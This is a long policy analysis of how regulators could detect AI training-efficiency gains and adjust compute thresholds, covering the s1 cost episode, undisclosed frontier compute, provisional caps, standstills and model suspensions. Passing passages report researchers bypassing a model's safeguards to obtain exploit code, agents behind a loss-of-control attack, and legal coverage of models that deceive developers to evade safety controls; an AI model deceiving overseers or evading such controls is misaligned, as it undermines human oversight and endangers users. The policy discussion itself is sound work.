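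Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how much AI research their AI systems carry out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Similarly, the experts advising California would make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A regulator could use these figures as a warning that efficiency may soon improve quickly. To revise a threshold, though, it would also need the training compute of particular models and their results on common tests.

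### The s1 false alarm

A few days after R1 shook the markets, Muennighoff and colleagues described a research model called s1 in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). Press reports put its training cost at under $50, which made it seem far cheaper than even V3. On a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, s1 scored 56.7 and o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, scored 44.6.

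The $50 paid only for fine-tuning. The researchers took an existing Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and trained it further on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips, which could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. Alibaba had trained the underlying model, with its 32.5 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (32.5 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

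The headline cost therefore left out about 140,000 times as much compute as it included. With that compute included, s1 took slightly more training compute than V3.

An authority that compared s1 with o1-preview only on mathematics, and counted only the compute used for fine-tuning, would have reported the largest efficiency gain in the history of the field. To avoid this error, an authority has to count the compute of any model that a developer builds on and use a broad set of tests. The base model for s1 already scored 84.0 on a standard set of mathematics problems, and fine-tuning raised this to 93.0. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, s1 scored 59.6 to o1-preview's 73.3, so it did not match o1-preview outside mathematics.

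Waiting for a reproduction would not have helped, because anyone with sixteen chips could repeat the fine-tuning and get the same result. The claim was true, and the researchers named the base model. Readers mistakenly compared the cost of fine-tuning with the cost of training whole models. An expert panel would probably have noticed this mistake within a day, but a government that read only the headlines might have demanded an emergency review.

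The same correction applies in a weaker form to models that learn from another model's answers. The commenter who discussed Gopher accepts that some of the large apparent gains of Qwen and R1 came from such distillation. A reviewer can add a base model's compute to the total for a model built on it because the two share parameters, but there is no agreed way to divide a teacher model's compute among the models that learned from it.

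s1 does matter for other kinds of rules. It shows how cheaply people can add skills to a model that is free to download, which weakens any limit on further training. The MIRI draft's limit for this is 10^23 FLOP, about 4,000 times what s1's fine-tuning used.

### Gains that nobody publishes

DeepSeek published V3's parameter count, token count and chip-hours, and the s1 researchers published almost everything. Leading American companies no longer publish such details. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some at the frontier. If he is right, some of the world's most capable models fell below the threshold in all three American state laws.

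The statement is credible because Anthropic knows its own compute, but it supports only limited conclusions. McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not say how he had counted. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a model that stays below 10^26 operations in pre-training could still exceed the law's threshold. This becomes more likely as reinforcement learning takes up more of the total.

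His statement also does not show a sudden gain. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP dates from October 2023. At 3× a year, efficiency would have improved about 32-fold by December 2026, so a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP would match one that needed about 3 × 10^27 with 2023 methods. Ordinary progress is enough to explain how frontier models could fall below the threshold. The threshold looks badly out of date, and a regular review should have caught that, but there may have been no breakthrough for an early review to examine.

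More worryingly, outsiders learned of the gain from a post that no law required McCandlish to write. A Claude model released in February could have been in use for ten months before the post. Anyone could test the models during that time, but a capability match needs a compute figure as well as a score, and there was no published method to reproduce. An expert panel could have acted on capability alone, and a state might have acted on intelligence or suspicion, but neither could have measured the gain without Anthropic's figures.

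The text of SB 53, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need additional legislation. It does not mention that a large company's best models might fall below the threshold. The law requires a transparency report for each new model above 10^26 operations, so a large developer can be fully subject to the law and still not have to publish one for its most capable model.

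La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* reports that when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it asked for the law to cover a wider range of training compute in future. According to McCandlish, the framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would start at 10^25 FLOP for large developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that to count as large, a company must train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

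A tenfold cut would presumably bring most frontier models back under the rules, though it would still not have covered V3, and nobody can confirm that it would cover Claude without the missing compute totals. Anthropic also has an interest in how the rules are designed. It already pays to comply with state safety rules, and its later draft bill would override some of the state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A legislator should ask for the compute data behind the 10^25 figure, although Anthropic's interest doesn't make the figure wrong.

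McCandlish also cited a California review in connection with the 10^26 threshold and the Hugging Face attack. He probably meant the expert report that Newsom released on 18 November. The state's announcement, carried by Random Lengths News, lists independent testing, wider incident reporting, limits on self-improving AI systems and the power to order emergency shutdowns. Neither the announcement nor CalMatters' summary mentions 10^26 or the training compute of the models behind the attack, so his post alone is weak evidence that California has officially found that those models fall below the threshold.

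The evidence that the definition of an incident was at fault is stronger. SB 53 limits reportable loss-of-control incidents to those that cause death or injury, and CalMatters notes that advocates want a lower bar to cover attacks like the recent ones. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, which might have applied to some of the agents. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that the governor's order asked the experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition. Lowering the compute threshold would not fix this, because a developer could have trained a model with ten times the threshold and still had no clear duty to report such an attack.

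### Combining the triggers

No single trigger catches both V3 and the Claude models. A capability match works for developers that publish their figures, including small foreign ones that a reporting duty might not reach, while a reporting duty works for large companies that keep their figures secret. An authority needs both, with expert alerts and incidents as a backup in case a developer hides a gain or fails to notice it. It should also accept requests for a review from treaty parties that provide evidence.

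The reporting duty should depend on the developer's size and cover all of its most capable models. If it applied only to models above the threshold, Anthropic would have had nothing to report about the models McCandlish described. Anthropic's criteria for large developers could be a starting point.

A developer should report when a model trained below the threshold matches a model above it on the agreed tests. Evaluators can check this without estimating efficiency. A developer should also report when a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result at least fivefold compared with its best method three months earlier. If efficiency improves 3× a year, three months of ordinary progress would bring a gain of about 1.3×, and even at 60× a year it would bring only 2.8×, so a fivefold gain exceeds ordinary progress on any current estimate. The twofold gain from Muon would not require a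 report, but a gain as large as the 7.2× that Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer would.

A developer could still make a threefold gain in each of three consecutive quarters, up to 27× in all, without reaching fivefold in any one quarter. The duty should therefore also apply to the total gain since the authority last set the threshold. If that total is five times what the schedule assumes, the threshold is five times too high, whether the cause was a breakthrough or a fast trend.

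The report can be short. It should give the total training compute, divided into pre-training, later training and the generation of training data, and name any base or teacher model. It should also state the test results, the earlier model used for comparison and the amount of compute at which the developer measured the gain, since gains can vary with scale. The authority doesn't need the method itself at this stage, which removes much of the commercial risk.

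California requires developers to report most incidents within 15 days, and those posing imminent danger within 24 hours. Illinois allows 72 hours for certain incidents, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Fifteen days would be fast enough for reporting an efficiency gain if the developer also had to report it before using the method in a run near the threshold. Reporting before the run matters more under a cap, because the authority cannot undo a finished model.

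Developers will sometimes be tempted not to report. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it treats as large. A fivefold efficiency gain would save $80 million on a training run that used to cost $100 million. Fines of $1 million won't persuade a company to reveal something so valuable, so the authority needs other ways of finding out. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Evaluators with that access could check a company's report against its training records. California's experts recommend extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about a method that their company has not disclosed.

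The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition burdens relatively harmless models. Limiting a reporting duty to large developers mostly avoids this problem, but it leaves out a small company that makes a breakthrough and publishes nothing. Outsiders could test that company's model once it was on the market, but they still wouldn't know how much compute was used to train it. Such a company would be less likely to go unnoticed under the MIRI draft treaty, because inspectors could ask for its compute figures before approving a training run.

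## Interim measures while the evidence is checked

After a trigger starts an early review, the authority still needs time to measure the gain. In the example of a cap at 10^24 FLOP, the new cap took effect three months after the efficiency gain, long enough for a cluster like DeepSeek's to finish five runs at the old cap. An interim measure is a temporary restriction that applies until the authority reaches a decision. The authority has to choose the measure before it knows how large the gain is, or whether there was one, so limiting the harm from a false alarm matters as much as acting quickly.

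The table lists six measures from lightest to heaviest. Several exist only in MIRI's draft treaty, and others come from laws written for different purposes.

| Measure | Legal basis or proposal | Whom it affects | Earliest start | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of runs in a band below the threshold | MIRI draft | Developers planning such runs | Days | Paperwork |
| Designation of a single model | EU AI Act | One provider | About two weeks, less if urgent | Testing and security duties, probably for six months or more |
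| Provisional threshold | MIRI draft | Every developer between the new figure and the old one | Same day | Paperwork, or blocked projects under a cap |
| Standstill on new runs in the band | MIRI draft | Developers about to start | Same day | Delay and idle chips |
| Limits on spreading the technique | MIRI draft | Researchers and publishers | Same day, but useless after publication | Lost research and weaker checking |
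| Suspension of a particular model | US export controls; two proposals | One developer and all its users | Same day | Users lose the service |

### Notification and designation

Under a notification duty, the authority learns who is planning a run in the band below the threshold, and therefore whom a heavier measure would affect, without stopping any run. Scher and colleagues would make this duty permanent for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and require developers to hand over all the training code and data before the run begins. An interim notice could be much shorter, because the authority needs only the planned compute, the start date, the location of the chips and whether the developer intends to use the new method.

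Developers have to give the notice before the run starts. A cluster like DeepSeek's reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 16.5 days, so if developers had 15 days after starting to report, as California allows for most incidents, the authority would learn of a run when it was almost finished.

The EU has a weak version of this measure. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes training compute and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission could request this documentation the day after a claimed breakthrough, but it would mostly learn about models that already exist. Models released under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

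European law is stronger on single models. Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Article 52 lets the Commission do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
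- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- results on capability tests
- reach in the European market, which the annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

On these criteria a model like V3 would be a plausible candidate, because of its parameter count and test scores.

Designation is a decision about one company, so the Commission does not have to wait months while Parliament and the Council consider whether to object, as it does for a new threshold. It must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip the wait in urgent cases. The provider then has the same duties as one whose model is above the threshold, but can keep selling the model. A mistaken designation is slow to undo, because the provider must wait six months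 before requesting a reassessment and must then give new reasons.

The Commission would need to make a separate designation decision for every model that used the new technique. Designation is also nearly useless under a cap, because the model has already been trained.

### A provisional threshold

A provisional threshold is a temporary lower figure that lapses unless somebody confirms it. Suppose a developer claims a tenfold gain, and a quick check against recent models gives a credible range of 3× to 12×. Dividing the cap of 10^24 FLOP by each end of that range gives two candidates:

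10^24 / 12 ≈ 8.3 × 10^22

10^24 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^23

The lower figure is fully cautious, while the higher one relies on the low estimate of the efficiency gain. Dividing the threshold by the claimed tenfold gain would give 10^23, but that would mean relying on the developer's own number. The table shows the overshoot for each choice under different possible gains. It ignores ordinary progress, which is small over a few weeks.

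| Provisional threshold (FLOP) | True gain 12× | True gain 10× | True gain 3× | No gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (no change) | 12 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3.3 × 10^23 | 4 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.7 × 10^23 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 8.3 × 10^22 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

A threshold of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP would still let developers reach four times the intended limit if the gain is at the top of the range. A threshold of 8.3 × 10^22 would keep them within the limit, but if the gain is only threefold, the authority would unnecessarily block every run between the two figures. At MIRI's price of about $1 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, those runs would cost roughly $83,000 to $330,000 each, which a university group or a small company could afford. A threshold of 1.7 × 10^23 corresponds to a gain of 6×, the geometric middle of the range, and is wrong by at most a factor of two in either direction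 as long as the gain is within the range.

For a cap, the cautious figure is better in the first weeks, since a delay is easier to undo than a finished model. This argument weakens as delays turn into cancelled projects, so the authority should raise the cap as soon as tests rule out the top of the range. The argument also depends on the 12× coming from evidence. If any headline could set the top of the range, the s1 episode would have justified a provisional cap about 140,000 times lower.

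Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, agreed to keep it.

American officials have used a similar power in drug law for decades. Under 21 USC 811(h), the Attorney General can temporarily place a substance in Schedule I, the most restrictive category, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". A permanent listing requires a scientific and medical evaluation and a review of eight factors, but a temporary listing requires a review of only three: the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. The temporary ban expires after two years, or three if proceedings for a permanent listing are under way.

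The Attorney General must publish the grounds for a temporary drug ban thirty days before it begins, which can prevent a mistake. In August 2016 the Drug Enforcement Administration announced a temporary ban on two compounds found in kratom, a plant that some people take for pain, and it withdrew the plan in October after a public outcry. Under a compute cap, thirty days' notice would leave time for nearly two training runs at the old limit on a cluster like DeepSeek's, and it would give developers a reason to hurry. A compute law should also require the grounds to be published, but let the restriction start immediately.

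Export law has a closer technical parallel. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions a holding category numbered 0Y521, which the US Commerce Department could use to publish temporary controls on AI models that meet set technical criteria. In January 2020, the department put software for training neural networks to analyse satellite imagery in this category. A listing lasts one year unless the department extends it, and it restricts only exports, so an American developer could keep training at home.

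### Knowing which runs are in the band

A provisional threshold works only if the authority can detect the runs it now forbids. Both figures in the example are inside the MIRI draft's monitored band, where developers would already have to declare every run. The band spans a factor of 100, so the authority could respond to any efficiency gain up to that size without extending its monitoring.

Without those declarations, inspectors would have to find the runs by finding the chips, and a more cautious provisional threshold would require them to find smaller clusters. At the per-chip speed of V3's training, finishing a run of 10^24 FLOP in thirty days takes about 1,100 chips of the H100's generation. A run of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP takes about 380, and one of 8.3 × 10^22 takes about 95. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and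 think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

An authority can't build a chip register during an emergency. The draft gives states 120 days to locate and declare every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, which is longer than the early review in the example would last.

Clusters of sixteen chips or fewer would stay outside the register. Under the drafters' favourable assumptions about speed, a sixteen-chip cluster would need about two months to reach the cautious limit of 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP and eight months to reach 3.3 × 10^23. It would reach about 4 × 10^22 during a thirty-day emergency order, so it could not exceed the cautious limit unless its run was already under way. It could exceed that limit if the order were extended to three months.

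The draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models can be lowered by less before it falls below the threshold where monitoring begins. If the new method also made further training twelve times more efficient, a fully cautious limit would be 8.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below that threshold. The authority would have to lower the threshold before it could enforce such a limit.

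Regulators have much less information under current laws. The same range of gains would put a provisional European threshold between 8.3 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a provisional American one between 8.3 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25. Developers don't have to declare planned runs in either band, so the regulator would have to rely on them to come forward and would have no earlier record to check them against.

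### A standstill on new runs

A standstill delays every new run in the band without changing the threshold. It requires no estimate of the efficiency gain, so an authority can impose one in the first few days, before it has a credible range for the gain, and replace it with a provisional threshold afterwards. A standstill is more restrictive than a provisional threshold because it also delays runs that even a fully cautious threshold would allow.

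Scher and colleagues provide two ways to impose a standstill. The technical body can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring indicates worrying capabilities or behaviour. A claimed efficiency gain might not meet that condition until somebody had trained a model with it. American or Chinese inspectors can also withhold the written approval that each run in the band needs. The draft sets no grounds for refusal, so either country could start a standstill immediately. Either could also use this power to hold back a commercial rival, though a time limit on refusals would reduce the temptation.

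At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, pausing a training run on 2,048 chips would cost about $98,000 a day, or $2.9 million over thirty days, if the chips sat idle. The owner could recover much of this by using them to serve existing models. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so they could resume the run with little lost work.

Inspectors could limit the standstill to runs that use the new technique. This is practical under the draft because they see the training code and may approve only methods on an official list. If the law gave them only compute figures, they would have to stop every run in the band.

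### Limits on spreading the technique

An authority can also try to keep the method from reaching other developers. The draft restricts research that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for advanced general-purpose AI. The technical body would either ban such research or allow it under monitoring, and states would have to prevent anyone from publishing, teaching or funding banned work. The head of the body could immediately change which research is restricted, again for thirty days. States would also set up secure channels for researchers to report accidental discoveries.

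Scher and colleagues cite the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government bar patent applicants from disclosing or even using their inventions. They also mention the government's 1979 attempt to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the courts never settled whether such secrecy is compatible with free speech.

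The same outcome is likely for AI methods. DeepSeek had already published V3's design when the markets reacted in January 2025, so a secrecy order then would have achieved nothing. An order could only work if a developer reported the gain confidentially before using it in a large run.

Secrecy also interferes with the review. If competing developers and university researchers can't see the method, they can't test whether the gain is real or how it varies with scale. The authority would have to give selected outside experts access under confidentiality rules. If the alarm proved false, secrecy would have delayed harmless research and made the error harder to discover. An authority should therefore confine secrecy to unpublished methods under a cap and keep it out of ordinary reporting laws.

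### Suspending a particular model

A US order in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can take a model off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

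The government was concerned about cyberattacks, not training efficiency. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often.

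On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, so an official could argue that the suspension produced a useful fix. Anthropic's own tests suggest it was a false alarm, but the company had a strong interest in that result.

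The legal basis was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department regularly uses such letters for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. In it, the department cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown doubts that either provision covers the order. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the order covered all foreign persons worldwide. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

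This kind of suspension would be a poor response to an efficiency gain, because it would keep users away from one model while its developer, and anyone else who had learned the method, trained others. It would do even less against a model like V3, whose parameters anyone could download. Suspension makes sense if the model itself is dangerous and its developer still controls access.

California may soon have a similar power. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced a report recommending that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control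 of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to block it. CalMatters reports that the power is meant for cases in which companies refuse to contain a system themselves. The power requires legislation, which lawmakers could introduce from 7 December.

Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the government would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and only the Commerce Department could make the request, according to a Reuters summary of Politico's reporting carried by CNA. The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

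The bill would presumably have prevented the June order in the form it took. Anthropic drafted the bill four months after losing its newest models to that order, so the clause deserves a careful reading. In the Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the competing FRONTIER Act. Much depends on how fast the judge would rule, and the press reports give no deadline.

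Both proposals set the bar too high for an efficiency gain. A method that cuts training compute tenfold poses no threat until a developer uses it to build something dangerous, so officials could not show an imminent catastrophe. A compute law needs its own standard for interim measures, such as credible evidence that the threshold now permits several times what was intended. Under a cap, I would have the court review the order after it is issued, as California does, because most of a training run would take place during even a two-week wait for a ruling.

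### Keeping temporary limits temporary

The main objection to all of these measures is that temporary restrictions tend to stay in place. Officials take the blame if they lift a limit and something goes wrong, while the people who would have benefited are scattered or don't know what they missed. For example, in February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all substances closely related to fentanyl. The statute allowed such a ban to last three years at most, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025.

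Congress may well have been right about fentanyl, and it voted each time, but the case still shows that an expiry date guarantees only another decision. The June suspension ended after 18 days even though it had no published expiry date, probably because a large company with many customers was pressing for it to end. A university group that had to shelve an $83,000 training run would not have that influence, so it depends more on formal safeguards.

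An expiry date protects best when the restriction ends unless someone renews it and renewal is difficult. The MIRI draft meets this test because both the United States and China must agree to any extension beyond thirty days. This may be too strict. If the review takes three months, a justified provisional cap could lapse after thirty days because one government objects, perhaps the one whose developers made the breakthrough. However, the draft does not expressly forbid the head of the technical body from issuing the same order again every thirty days, which could keep a cap in place without that agreement. A better rule would let the first order run until the review's deadline and allow a second only if there is new evidence.

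A duty to give reasons would have helped in June. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company had to work out what to fix. In a compute emergency, the authority can publish the estimated range, the models it compared and the calculation behind the provisional figure without revealing the method. Other researchers could then challenge the 12× estimate, and if they succeeded, the provisional threshold would rise within days.

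California's report would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order once the danger passes, and investigate every case afterwards. The June order shows how hard it can be to keep a measure narrow. It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from other users, so everyone lost access. A standstill limited to one training technique would also become too broad if inspectors could not recognise the technique in a developer's code.

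For a 10^24 FLOP cap with a monitored band, the least restrictive sequence would begin with a standstill of a few days, limited to runs that use the new method. Once the authority had a credible range for the efficiency gain, it would replace the standstill with a provisional threshold of 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP and publish its reasons. It would then raise the threshold each time the upper estimate fell, without waiting for the review to finish. A drop from 12× to 6×, for example, would raise the threshold to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

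## Carrying out the early review and setting the new threshold

In the example, the provisional threshold is 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP once tests have ruled out any gain above 6×. The early review has to replace that cautious figure with one that developers can plan around. No law or treaty draft sets out the whole procedure, so the timetable below is a proposal that fits the review into the three months assumed earlier.

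| Day | Step | Cap in force (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A trigger fires, and the authority publishes the question and appoints reviewers | 10^24, with a standstill on runs that use the new method |
| 5 | The developer hands over compute totals and test results | 8.3 × 10^22, provisional |
| 10 to 60 | Reviewers train matching models with the old and new methods | Rises to 1.7 × 10^23, provisional |
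| 75 | The authority publishes its decision and reasons | 1.7 × 10^23, provisional |
| 90 | The new cap takes effect and the provisional one ends | 2 × 10^23 |

### The question and the evidence

The authority should ask the reviewers only to estimate the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to match a model trained at the threshold with methods already taken into account. If the review also reopens whether the original threshold was right, people with older complaints will add competing demands, like those the European Commission faced in 2025. The reviewers should publish an estimate even if the gain is too small to justify a change, because the next review will need it as a baseline.

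Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would let its technical body see the code and data for any run in the monitored band and ask for copies of the model, including the finished version. The body could also require tests of these models specifically to find out whether the thresholds need revising.

The same draft would make developers reluctant to cooperate, because it requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. An American developer that explained a fivefold gain to the reviewers would also be revealing it to the Chinese government, and a Chinese developer would have the same concern about the American government.

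To avoid this, the developer could run its method on chips that the reviewers watch. The reviewers could then measure the gain by counting the operations and testing the finished models, without taking the code. This arrangement would require an exception to the treaty's information-sharing rule and would make it harder for inspectors to recognise the method in other developers' runs.

### From a measured gain to a new cap

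Gundlach and colleagues allow an efficiency gain to change with scale. If the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to match what the old method achieves with C FLOP, the gain at that scale is f(C). The authority therefore divides a threshold T by f(T), the gain at the threshold. The table shows a hypothetical method whose gain grows from 3× at 10^22 FLOP to 5× at 10^24, and what would follow if it kept growing at that rate.

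| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Gain | Compute with the new method (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (MIRI draft, monitoring) | 3× | 3.3 × 10^21 |
| 10^24 (MIRI draft, prohibition) | 5× | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| 10^25 (EU) | 6.5× | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California, New York, Illinois) | 8.3× | 1.2 × 10^25 |

If the authority applied the gain measured at 10^26 to a cap at 10^24, the new cap would be 1.7 times too strict. If it used the gain measured at 10^22 instead, the cap would be 1.7 times too lax.

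Experiments can show whether a particular method behaves like this. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and reverted four features that researchers had improved since 2017, such as the way the model keeps track of word order. The improvements saved about the same share of compute at every size tested, whereas the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale. But the largest model in these tests had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

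In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted statistical models to the results of past language models and found instead that changes in how well models benefit from scale had contributed very little. The controlled experiments are better evidence on this point because developers were using more compute every year while their methods improved, so the historical data can't easily separate the effects of the two.

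Small tests can still mislead reviewers. Gundlach and colleagues compared two rules for dividing compute between model size and training text. The rules became almost equally efficient within the range covered by the older rule's original tests, but the difference between them grew at larger scales. Reviewers who tested only small models would have concluded that the newer rule brought hardly any gain.

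With a cap at 10^24 FLOP, the reviewers can do a full-size training run, so they don't have to extrapolate. A cluster like DeepSeek's needs 16.5 days for that run with the old methods and about 12 more days for a set of smaller runs with both the old and new methods. At 10^26 FLOP, the full-size run alone would cost about $100 million at MIRI's price and occupy the same cluster for four and a half years.

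Past progress is also an uncertain guide to how methods would develop under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because developers were scaling up. If a treaty ended that growth, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks that sudden architectural improvements that work far below frontier compute are rare, but that impression comes from a period when the leading companies had little need for such improvements.

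The reviewers also have to check whether the existing cap already accounts for part of the gain. Suppose the developer in the example got its tenfold figure by comparing the new method with a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models were already common when the cap was set, and Gundlach and colleagues credit that design with a gain of about 2×. The reviewers would divide the tenfold figure by 2, which leaves a new gain of about 5×.

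Division gives only a rough answer, because gains overlap. Training the comparison model with every method already in use is better, and under the MIRI draft, the official list of approved techniques shows which methods those are. Without an agreed baseline, each side can choose one that suits it. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can seem to improve exponentially when measured against one older algorithm and not at all when measured against another.

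In the example, the reviewers settle on a range of 4× to 6× and the authority adopts 5×:

10^24 / 5 = 2 × 10^23

If the true gain is 6×, this cap is only 1.2 times too high. If the cap was scheduled to fall by 3× a year, it would have reached 6.3 × 10^23 by month 5, when the review ends. The authority would divide that by five, giving 1.3 × 10^23, and let the schedule continue from there.

### Whether a gain should lower the threshold

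After measuring an efficiency gain, regulators still have to decide whether to lower or raise the threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but also a reason to raise it if the rules would otherwise burden many startups and academic groups. Regulators who raise it for this reason accept more risk. Heim and Koessler also expect precautionary thresholds to rise as today's largest models pass safety tests.

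The disagreement is mostly about what the threshold is for. Suppose the method in the table appeared while the EU's threshold was still 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission wanted to track a fixed level of danger, it would cut the threshold to 1.5 × 10^24. If it wanted to cover only the leading models, the efficiency gain alone would be no reason to change the figure, since developers would still use the most compute for their largest models. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about 4× a year, so a threshold that follows the leaders would rise to 4 × 10^25 within a year. The two figures differ by a factor of 26, and the Commission could not choose between them by measurement.

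The AI Act doesn't make the purpose of its threshold clear. Article 51(3) lists both better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. Heim and Koessler suspect that including hardware was a misunderstanding, because cheaper computation doesn't change what a model at the threshold can do. A legislature that wants both to track the leading models and to guard against a specific danger should write a separate threshold for each purpose.

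A cap is easier to set because its purpose is to prevent a danger. Better defences can only reduce the cut needed, so 2 × 10^23 is the lowest figure that the efficiency gain can justify in the example. Any government that wants a higher figure should have to show which defences have improved.

### Who decides, and how fast the decision binds

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an emergency cut lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. Under one article the technical body only proposes them, while under two others it may make them itself, subject to a veto by either country. If the body can make them itself, an ordinary cut would stand if neither government responded but an emergency cut would lapse, which the drafters probably didn't intend.

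Lowering the cap is easier than raising it only during those thirty days, because the emergency power requires that inaction create a security risk, and a delay in raising the cap rarely does. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes an outdated cap harder to change. The other member states have no vote, though they can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The draft sets no deadline for reviewing a threshold.

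An earlier treaty proposal also bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires safeguards from 10^21 FLOP, but it has no emergency clause for changing either threshold. Member states would review the ban at least once a year, but the proposal has no voting rule, no right to call an extra meeting and no date on which a new threshold becomes binding. It requires emergency plans only for stopping a dangerous training run or withdrawing access to a model.

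In that proposal, a future agency could lift the ban only with compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI safely. No such condition applies to lowering the threshold, so lowering it is easier in principle. The proposal also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. V3's training relied heavily on 8-bit arithmetic, so on a literal reading much of it wouldn't count. Reviewers therefore need the power to correct definitions as well as numbers.

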